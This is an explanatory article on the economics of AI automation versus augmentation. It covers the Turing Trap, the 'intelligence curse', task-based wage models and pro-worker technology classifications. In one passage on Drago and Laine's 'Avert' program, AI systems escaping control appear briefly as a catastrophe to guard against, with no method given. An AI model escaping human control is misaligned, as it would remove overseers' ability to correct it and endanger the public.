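# Keeping humans economically essential through augmentation and diffused AI

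## What the strategy is and what it is meant to protect

Some economists and AI researchers want developers and governments to build, distribute and regulate artificial intelligence so that production keeps depending on ordinary people. They want people to stay economically essential, meaning that those in power would lose a large share of output if people stopped working. Having a job is not enough, because a country could pay every adult to do unnecessary work, such as sweeping clean floors. The strategy is meant to protect people's leverage, which is their ability to get concessions from the powerful because they can withhold something the powerful need.

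The strategy responds to a worry that labor-replacing AI could remove one of the main reasons states and companies invest in people, which is that they need people's work. A government that lives on taxes collects more when its citizens are educated and free to start businesses, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. A company short of engineers raises salaries and, in Silicon Valley, offers perks such as laundry service. If machines did the work, spending on schools and salaries would bring no return, and people who wanted them would have to rely on their votes, the threat of unrest or the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Drago and Laine (2025) call this loss of incentive "the intelligence curse" in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*.

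### Some terms

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Reading a mammogram is one task in a radiologist's job. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) counts twenty-six others, including comforting a worried patient.

Automation means a machine takes over a task that people used to do. Augmentation means a tool makes people better at tasks they keep or lets them do new ones. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives everyday examples of both. Measuring a diabetic's blood sugar once took expertise, and automation has made it cheap and nearly effortless. A laser level helps a builder frame a house more squarely, but the builder still has to know how to frame one.

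Augmentation and automation are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Jet engines let each pilot move far more passengers per hour, which could have reduced the number of pilots, but demand for flights grew so much that the number rose. Brynjolfsson says in a note that the distinction is clear in theory but trickier in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues replace it with five kinds of technology, only one of which they consider unambiguously good for workers.

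Full substitution means that AI and robots do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. In a bakery, for example, machines would knead and bake, invent the recipes, calm angry customers, repair the oven and deal with the health inspector, all for less than the staff would cost. The same would be true of every other workplace.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. A shop owner with suitable hardware could run such a model on the premises, adapt it to the shop's stock, and keep using it if the developer went out of business. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, adapts over many steps, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent asked to arrange a weekend away would compare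 trains, buy the tickets, and book a different hotel if the first one was full.

As of December 2026, the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but it has not fully replaced human workers.

### Licklider's partnership

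The hope that people and computers would work as partners is much older than the worry that people will lose leverage. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which in turn depends on the tree for food.

In 1957 Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs, and spent hours converting other researchers' measurements into a common form so that he could compare them in seconds. He was the only subject, and he knew the sample was inadequate. A computer could take over most of this preparation. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which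 the machine had no routine.

Licklider also distinguished partnerships from some automated systems of his day, in which the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing what engineers had found infeasible to automate. Economists and engineers now speak of human-in-the-loop production wherever a person performs, directs or approves a necessary step, so the term covers both arrangements. The distinction matters for any attempt to keep people in production, because operators of the second kind keep their position only until somebody automates the remaining step.

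Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent either. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only that "a fairly long interim" would come first. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wanted the partnership because he expected a person and a machine together to think better than a person alone, and the connection with wages and political power came later.

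### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made that connection. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed testing a machine by whether it could imitate a human so well that its answers were indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks that imitation has been the goal of a great deal of AI research ever since, and that it is a bad one to concentrate on. The argument goes roughly like this:

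- When AI enables people to do things they could not do before, people and machines are complements. Production still needs the people, so they keep bargaining power at work and in politics.
- When AI replicates what people already do, it is a substitute for them. Employers can replace them, and more of the gains go to the owners and designers of the machines.
- A fully automated economy could in principle still share its output widely. But the recipients would depend on the decisions of those who controlled the technology, and would be badly placed to resist if those decisions changed.
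- Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, which makes the position harder to escape. An equilibrium in which the powerless have no way to improve their lot is what he calls the Turing Trap.

The third step matters most, because without it one could automate everything and send out checks. Brynjolfsson supports this step with the precedent of free trade. Economists recommended free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but he writes that the winners went back on their half of the bargain once they had become more powerful.

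He also argues that workers' power comes from their knowledge. No one person can know everything it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so companies have had to rely on many people who each know part of it. An employer cannot confiscate what an employee knows. Economists who study incomplete contracts, which cannot cover every eventuality, find that control of an indispensable asset gives its holder bargaining power, and know-how is such an asset. Once a machine contains the know-how, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it.

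History supports the optimistic half of the argument only in part. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and about 60 percent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but in those centuries each new machine left people plenty to do. Brynjolfsson himself warns that past performance guarantees nothing. In his thought experiment, someone automates every job in ancient Greece, and the Greeks get unlimited clay pots but no modern medicine. He concludes that the real value must lie in new things rather than in cheaper old ones. That seems right, but it does not show that people will be the ones doing the new things, because a sufficiently general AI could both invent the medicine and treat the patients.

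Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and lawmakers all have excessive incentives to automate. He wants to remove those incentives, but he does not want to slow the technology down.

### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine start from a harsher assumption. They take seriously the leading AI companies' stated aim of building artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that once such systems exist, a company that keeps its staff loses to one that doesn't. In their account, replacement starts with a freeze on entry-level hiring, moves up through management, and in a few firms eventually reaches the chief executive.

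Drago and Laine compare what would happen to the rest of society to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals gains little from building schools. One that gets its money from AI companies would be in the same position, and Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger, because oil states still need some people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. Oil states also have a reason to diversify before the oil runs out, while AI does not run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching government budgets for the first signs of this effect. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent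 in Saudi Arabia.

The inclusion of Norway and Oman is a reason for caution about that comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, repeats it and lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, points the other way. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had broadly similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. The resource curse is therefore a pressure on governments, and a ruler who fears the population may resist it even when the state doesn't depend on them for revenue.

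People inside the AI industry share the concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that democracy ultimately rests on the population being necessary to the economy, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that is no longer true.

### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine propose a program in three parts. One part, "Avert", means hardening the world against AI catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and use AI to rewrite vulnerable software. They think this matters for jobs because fear of catastrophe is the strongest argument for restricting AI to a few hands, and that restriction is the surest way to bring on the intelligence curse. If defenses are good enough, governments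 have less reason to centralize AI.

"Diffuse" means spreading AI capability, and control over it, to many people and organizations. It has two stages.

In the first, developers try to prolong the period in which people and AI complement each other. Drago and Laine would favor tools that leave direction, context and judgment to a person over agents that do everything from planning to execution. A longer period is better for two reasons. Politics is slow, and a society that discovers and undergoes full automation within one election cycle will probably handle it badly. Also, while people are still productive, many more of them can acquire their own savings, data, skills and businesses in the AI economy, whereas a quick jump to full automation would leave most of these with a few AI companies.

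In the second stage, people's own work matters less and less, and they stay in the economy by owning and controlling AI. They set goals, delegate work to agents that act for them, and earn income from those agents. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that a human is always in charge.

"Democratize" means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve, through campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check an executive branch that uses AI. It also means preparing to distribute AI's proceeds, perhaps through a public wealth fund, in case many people can no longer contribute economic value.

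Drago and Laine say augmentation is not a permanent fix, since they see no fundamental barrier to AI eventually doing every task that people can. They argue that temporary solutions are still worth having, because a society that reaches the next stage free and prosperous will know more and have better tools. They cite Licklider's 1960 paper, which also described an interim period, as an early version of their vision. For the strategy to work, ownership has to be widespread before AI stops complementing human workers. In April 2025 they expected the complementary period to last at least a few more years, partly because the trend at the time implied that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks reliably. Progress since then has been faster than that trend.

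They also concede that augmentation may reward exceptional talent most, and so widen inequality. They reply that even if only a small fraction of people stayed economically relevant, states would still want to invest in people to find the exceptional ones. That is a reason to fund schools and talent searches, but a much weaker reason to look after the ordinary people who aren't selected, whom the strategy was meant to protect.

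The general idea of steering AI toward complementing people has become respectable. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three other economists released the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement supporting this idea, with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days, Axios reported nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. So many people can sign the statement because it commits them to very little, and disagreements begin over specific measures.

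### The parts of the strategy

Those measures fall into six groups. Tools, incentives and rules are mostly meant to prolong the complementary period, while personal AI and ownership are meant to outlast it. Access matters both during that period and after it.

- Tools: AI products that extend what a worker can do, in place of products that do the work alone.
- Incentives: taxes and subsidies that make employing a person cheaper relative to buying a machine.
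- Rules: legal requirements that a person perform or approve some step of production.
- Access: the availability to ordinary people and small firms of open-weight models and of frontier models, the most capable ones in existence at a given time.
- Personal AI: a system adapted to one person, acting for that person and under that person's control. Drago and Laine went on to run a company, Workshop Labs, that tried to build this; it later joined the AI company Thinking Machines.
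- Ownership: a stake for ordinary people in AI labor, meaning work done by AI agents that someone can own, rent out or sell.

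## What makes human work essential to production

To judge these measures, one needs to know what makes an economy depend on people's work and what would end that dependence.

### Jobs, pay and being needed

Today most adults of working age have a job, most jobs in rich countries pay enough to live on, and the economy would stop if everyone stayed home. AI could end some of these conditions while leaving others in place, which is easy to overlook because they now occur together.

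A person can have a job without being essential. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer who profits from publicly demonstrating a machine, because the demonstration lowers the value of the people the machine could replace. Automation can therefore reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs.

People who still work can also be paid well even when work hardly matters to the economy as a whole. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers' total income collapses as automation nears completion because people fill fewer and fewer jobs, even though average income in the remaining jobs can hold steady or grow without limit. Looking only at the remaining workers' salaries would therefore miss the collapse.

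Finally, people can be essential as a group and get little for it. Migrants make up roughly 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, according to *Life after work*, an essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that wants full automation. Qatar could hardly function without these workers, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, whose minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. Employers have little reason to make concessions to a migrant they can replace with another.

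Human work is essential to production to the extent that output would fall if people stopped working. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, ends *We Won't be Missed* with a version of this test. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with artificial general intelligence we would not be missed.

How essential human work is to production depends on how many people stop working and for how long. Dockworkers can close a port if they all stop together, but a single absence barely affects it. If the port can install automatic cranes within a year, the dockworkers have leverage only until then.

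### The test in numbers

Economists often describe production with a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, has just two inputs here:

Y = (aH^r + (1 − a)M^r)^(1/r)

- Y is total output.
- H is the amount of human work and M the amount of machine work.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight human work has in production.
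- s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily producers swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, producers use about 5 percent more machine work per hour of human work when s is 0.5, and about 20 percent more when s is 2.
- r equals (s − 1)/s. It is only a way of putting s into the exponent, and comes to −1 when s is 0.5 and to 0.5 when s is 2.

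If a = 0.5, H = 1 and s = 0.5, increasing machine work from 1 to 10 raises output to 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or about 1.82. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the labor share is aH^r divided by the sum inside the brackets. That share is 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent, up from 50 percent when machine work was 1. As H shrinks toward zero, 0.5/H grows without limit, so output falls toward zero however many machines there are.

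When s is 2, the same growth in machines raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.33. The labor share falls to about 24 percent. The machines alone would still produce 2.5, so removing everyone would cut output by about 42 percent.

| Machine work | s | Output | Wage | Labor share | Loss if half stop | Loss if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 33% | 100% |
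| 10 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% | 48% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 27% | 75% |
| 10 | 2 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% | 14% | 42% |
| 100 | 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 5% | 17% |

Wages rise in both cases. With 100 units of machine work, people earn more when s is 2 than when it is 0.5, even though the economy would keep 83 percent of its output without them when s is 2. So a rising wage is poor evidence that people are still essential. The labor share is a better guide, but it reflects what the last hour of work adds, so it can understate how much output would fall if everyone stopped working.

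Historical estimates of s are mostly on the favorable side. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a literature survey that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, and other recent estimates that range from 0.4 to 0.7. The paper also notes that a chip today has 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. One would expect this if computing and everything else were complements, because income would shift to whatever remained scarce as computing became abundant.

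However, these estimates come from a period when machines could not do most of what people did, so they don't show what happens when machines learn the remaining tasks. The two-input formula can't show this either, because it treats human work and machine work as permanently different things. Answering the question requires looking at individual tasks.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would be no larger than the output of that one. They call the limiting task a weak link, and others call it a bottleneck task. For example, computers can invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

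When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and their work there becomes more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb study this in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's model of production in which one bad component ruins the whole, as a rubber seal did on the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them.

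Suppose a consultant has two tasks, finding facts and advising the client. The quality of each equals the fraction of the day spent on it, and the value of the work is the two qualities multiplied together. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software takes over the fact-finding at a quality of 0.8, the consultant can spend all day advising, and the value rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Software of any quality above 0.25 would be an improvement, but without the consultant the value would be zero because nobody would advise the client.

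Now a second program becomes able to advise at a quality of 0.9, and the two programs together reach 0.72. The consultant is still better than the program and may well keep the job, but if the consultant quit, the firm would now lose a tenth of the product instead of all of it. The firm's potential loss can shrink in this way even before it buys the second program. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may become more valuable even as the firm's alternative to that worker improves.

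In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) finds the same reversal for the whole economy. Automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, but automating all of them lowers it.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of US productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened. Machines took over task after task, but people remained essential because some tasks always remained that only they could do.

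### How people can lose leverage before the last task goes

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows why people aren't necessarily safe even if machines can't do everything. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, with a frontier of automation that moves up the ranking. Machines can do every task below the frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it.

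In one example, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2, so the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks, and soon afterward they fall by about 85 percent. They reach the bottom when machines can do ten of every eleven tasks and the eleventh still requires a person.

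This happens because all the workers have crowded into the last eleventh of the tasks, and they now supply those tasks as amply as the machines supply the rest. Labor is no longer scarce, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. The point at which labor stops being scarce depends only on how much capital and labor there is, not on the elasticity s, so it would be the same even if s is as low as historical estimates suggest.

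People in this position are essential and badly paid. A complete walkout would still reduce output to zero, because nothing else can do the remaining tasks. But Korinek and Suh's formula implies that if half the workers walked out, output would fall by about 19 percent, compared with nearly half when wages were at their peak. The workers' leverage would therefore depend on nearly all of them walking out, which is hard to organize among people with low wages and few savings.

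A collapse in wages needn't be permanent. Automation raises the return on capital, which leads people to invest more, and more capital makes labor scarce again. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once investment catches up. This recovery requires a lasting supply of tasks that machines can't yet do. If there is a limit to how complex a task human brains can handle, machines eventually pass it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

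Korinek and Suh don't expect new jobs to prevent this, because new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result, judging it and trying again. A machine that can already do each of these can do the new job as soon as it exists. The argument is weaker while machines still lack some of the abilities.

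It is much less clear how soon the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Both simulations base the pace of automation on historical data, so their dates may be too late if AI improves faster than earlier machines did. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also expect the fraction of tasks that people perform to decline ever more slowly.

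### Full substitution

Restrepo works out what happens at the end of this process under two assumptions. The first is that a finite amount of computing resources, or compute, will eventually be enough to do any given kind of work, including physical work by controlling robots. The second is that the supply of compute grows without limit.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Plausible examples are producing energy, growing food, moving goods and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as examples, and says academic economics may be another.

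Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, but they may leave some supplementary work to people because the compute may be more useful elsewhere. As Fortune (2026) summarized the argument, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. People would keep these jobs because the economy didn't depend on them.

Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, people's contribution is added to that of the machines and no longer multiplies it. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

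Y = A × (Q + C × H)

Here Q is the total amount of compute, H is the number of workers, C is the compute needed to do one worker's job, and A is the value of what one unit of compute produces. The wage is A × C. Nobody would pay a worker more than this, because the same amount would buy enough compute to do the job.

Suppose one unit of compute produces $2 worth of output an hour, and doing a bookkeeper's job takes 10 units. The bookkeeper then can't earn more than $20 an hour. If better software cuts the requirement to 5 units, the limit falls to $10.

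An economy of 1,000 such workers, each worth 10 units of compute, has labor worth 10,000 units. If it also has 10,000 units of actual compute, output is $40,000 an hour and the labor share is 50 percent. If compute grows to 990,000 units, output rises to $2 million an hour. The workers still earn $20 an hour each, but their share is now 1 percent. If half of them stopped working, output would fall by 0.5 percent.

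Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains come to at most about 10^28, so the labor share would be practically zero. But he puts current computing capacity at 10^21, based on an estimate from 2023. Humanity's brains together still exceed that by a factor of at least 80,000, and compute would have to double sixteen times or more to match them. Brains may be a bad measure of how much compute machines need, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic with almost no computation. The near-zero labor share is a long-run result, and the model has no timeline for reaching it.

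The path of wages during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate each task, the transition is uneven. Workers whose tasks have not yet been automated earn large premiums, then lose them abruptly when someone works out how to automate the last task.

Both of Restrepo's assumptions are open to challenge:

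- Physical work may hold out. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that many things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. If some physical bottlenecks continue to need people, the labor share can stay above zero even with unlimited compute. Better robots would remove this protection.
- For some work, being human is part of the product. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, give the example of athletes. They add that this may not matter much for growth, since an economy can expand indefinitely without more sport. So it protects some jobs and does little for leverage.
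- Compute may stay expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have some work because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo argued that two parties gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, when each does the work for which it gives up least. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time away from surgery.

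The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't determine how much the weaker party earns. Suppose an hour of machine time produces either 100 reports or 20 meals, and an hour of human time produces one report or one meal. Each meal takes machine time that could have produced five reports, or human time that could have produced only one. So the person has a comparative advantage in cooking and should cook. But if machine time costs $1 an hour, a machine-made meal costs five cents, so a cook who makes one meal an hour can earn at most five cents an hour.

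The principle of comparative advantage also doesn't require machines to leave cooking to people. If compute keeps growing and the number of cooks doesn't, the economy ends up with a glut of reports and a shortage of meals. It then becomes worthwhile to use machines for cooking too. Restrepo uses this argument to explain why machines take over every bottleneck, even those at which people have a comparative advantage.

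In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) treats an AI that can do any job as an enormous addition to the supply of labor. In a standard model where labor and capital have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in labor with the same amount of capital cuts wages to a tenth. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages stay the same. But if production also needs land or energy, and investment can't supply more of them, wages fall even when capital grows as fast as labor.

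Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died, workers became scarce and wages recovered. AI workers could push wages down to what it costs to run them, which may be much less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett guessed in January 2025 that there was about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He didn't conclude that people would starve, since they might live on investments, welfare or charity.

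Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole should earn at least what they earned before AI. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Much of his disagreement with Barnett is about those resources. Thompson and colleagues think the benefit to workers is "much less assured". They object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, when the relevant comparison is with today's partly automated economy.

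Even if Restrepo is right about wages, comparative advantage doesn't give workers leverage. Suppose machine time costs $400 an hour, so a machine-made meal costs $20. The cook can now earn up to $20 an hour and perhaps live decently. But if the cook asks for $21 an hour, the employer can have a machine make the meal for $20.

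## Tools that extend workers' skills and tools that replace them

A tool that helps people do their jobs can also make those people easier to replace. Satellite navigation helps a taxi driver find an address, but it also lets a taxi company hire drivers who don't know the city. Anyone who wants AI tools to keep people essential therefore has to ask how well an employer with the tool could manage without its current workers.

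Acemoglu and colleagues use their five kinds of technology to identify which technologies are pro-worker, meaning that they make people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what people can do. They define expertise as the know-how for a particular task. Expertise commands a high price only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it.

Lives depend on both school crossing guards and air traffic controllers, but in the US guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school can therefore cover a shortage of guards by training some parents, but an airport can't replace controllers that quickly.

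### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The essay's main example is a hypothetical about aircraft mechanics and technicians. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and the job takes specialized training and federal certification. In the example, an airline could buy one of three AI tools.

- The Automator uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified person through inspections and repairs. The person only has to handle basic tools and follow instructions, and the developers hope that robots will eventually do that part too.
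- The Assistant works with a trained technician, who uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data. The software suggests tests and procedures, fills in the paperwork, and generates practice cases. Technicians can take on rare and complicated faults that they couldn't have handled before.
- Liftoff helps aircraft technicians learn to maintain spacecraft, through simulated repairs at first and then through live support on the job.

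Acemoglu and colleagues expect the Automator to reduce technicians' pay, even if the robots never work and the airline hires more people, because the airline would no longer have to pay for a scarce skill. They consider the Assistant much closer to pro-worker, but novices who use it might become new competition for experienced technicians. Only Liftoff is unequivocally pro-worker in their view, because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet, so the trainees take nobody's work.

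They also see some merit in the Automator, which would open the job to people who would earn less elsewhere. They admit that the first generation of spacecraft technicians may be unhappy when Liftoff II trains their competitors even faster.

The Assistant could become the Automator more easily than the example suggests. Its developers train it on a vast set of cases from experienced technicians, and records of how technicians respond to its suggestions would give them the data they need to build the Automator. A few updates could then turn the Assistant an airline has bought into the Automator. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves warn that firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' expert work, after which the experts become expendable.

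### Five kinds of technology

The classification behind these examples looks like this, mostly with illustrations from electrical work:

| Kind | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
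| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Clip-on blood oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

A labor-augmenting technology makes workers better at tasks they already do, and a capital-augmenting one improves the machines already in use. Neither moves tasks between people and machines, so labor's share of income hardly changes. Wages can rise or fall because prices respond. If an electrician installs twice as much cable in an hour but the price per meter falls by 60 percent, an hour's work brings in 20 percent less.

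This holds only for narrow improvements. According to an endnote in the essay, if machines became more productive at every task, employers would shift tasks to them, much as they do with automation. A new AI model that is better at everything could therefore have the same effect as automation, even if nobody designed it to replace workers.

The classification builds on a more formal study, *Tasks at work* (2025), in which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo warn against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside people. They divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born abroad, and compared changes in the groups' wages from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups. When a group gained 10 percent in new tasks, its relative wages rose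 by 8.5 percent and its hours worked per person rose by 26 percent. Differences in skill-biased augmenting technology explained at most a few percentage points of the variation. These are relative wages, so the estimates don't show whether automation made workers as a whole richer or poorer.

**Automating technologies.** Automation reduces the labor share in the industry that adopts it. Its effect on expertise varies more than the table implies, because it depends on which tasks are automated. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over the prospect of AI writing the stories.

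In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) tested this idea on 303 US occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared, and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. In occupations that had lost their easier tasks, wages rose and employment fell relative to the rest of the economy, while the opposite happened in occupations that had lost their harder ones.

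When computers took over routine entries, bookkeepers and accounting clerks kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Computers took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work and left them the counting and stocking. The number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

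If their explanation is right, the number of people in an occupation is a poor guide to their bargaining power. There are now more inventory clerks than accounting clerks, but an employer can replace an inventory clerk more easily than it could in 1980.

**Expertise-leveling technologies** let less expert workers do what previously took a specialist. With a pulse oximeter, a meter that clips onto a patient's finger, a medical technician can read the patient's blood oxygen level in seconds. This once took one person to draw the blood, another to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician becomes more valuable, and the others may become less valuable unless they can move on to harder work.

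Ride-hailing apps did something similar to taxi driving. Acemoglu and colleagues say the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by around 60 percent from 2000 to 2018, but the counts in their endnotes, about 289,000 and 780,000, imply growth of 170 percent. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average.

In a blog post about the essay, the economist Gans says he thinks this category exposes a contradiction in the idea of pro-worker technology. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, he writes, so a technology that spreads it will tend to lower its price. A pro-worker technology would have to give more people expertise while also making that expertise more valuable. He compares this with universal education. People who could read did very well when few others could, and reading stopped earning much of a premium once everyone learned, but people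 don't call schools anti-worker for that reason.

The contradiction is real if the aim is to protect each worker's pay, but it matters less if the aim is to keep the economy dependent on people. After literacy spread, an employer could easily replace one literate clerk with another, but still couldn't run the office without literate people. Schools taught people to read, whereas satellite navigation finds the route for drivers and leaves them only the driving, which self-driving taxis are now starting to take over. So it matters a great deal whether a leveling tool teaches its users or merely gives them instructions, and the category includes both kinds.

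**New task-creating technologies** give people work that requires new knowledge. Ethernet, fiber-optic cable and lighting that responds to people in a room, for example, all gave electricians more to plan, install and maintain. Data science is another example. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and in 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues class only this kind of technology as unambiguously pro-worker. It adds tasks for people to do, which raises labor's share of income, and it creates demand for a skill without devaluing other workers' skills.

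They concede that a new job doesn't always involve new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, where people can learn the work quickly. The pay was correspondingly low, and automation now threatens many of these jobs.

Skilled new work only partly replaces the work that automation takes away. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes research by Autor and three colleagues on Americans with newly created job titles. These workers earn more than similar people in older occupations, and the premium is four times larger when the new work comes from technology. This premium shrinks as more people learn the skill, as Gans's argument implies. People under 30 and people with more education are most likely to get the new jobs, so a 58-year-old cable installer who loses work to a robot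 is unlikely to become a data scientist.

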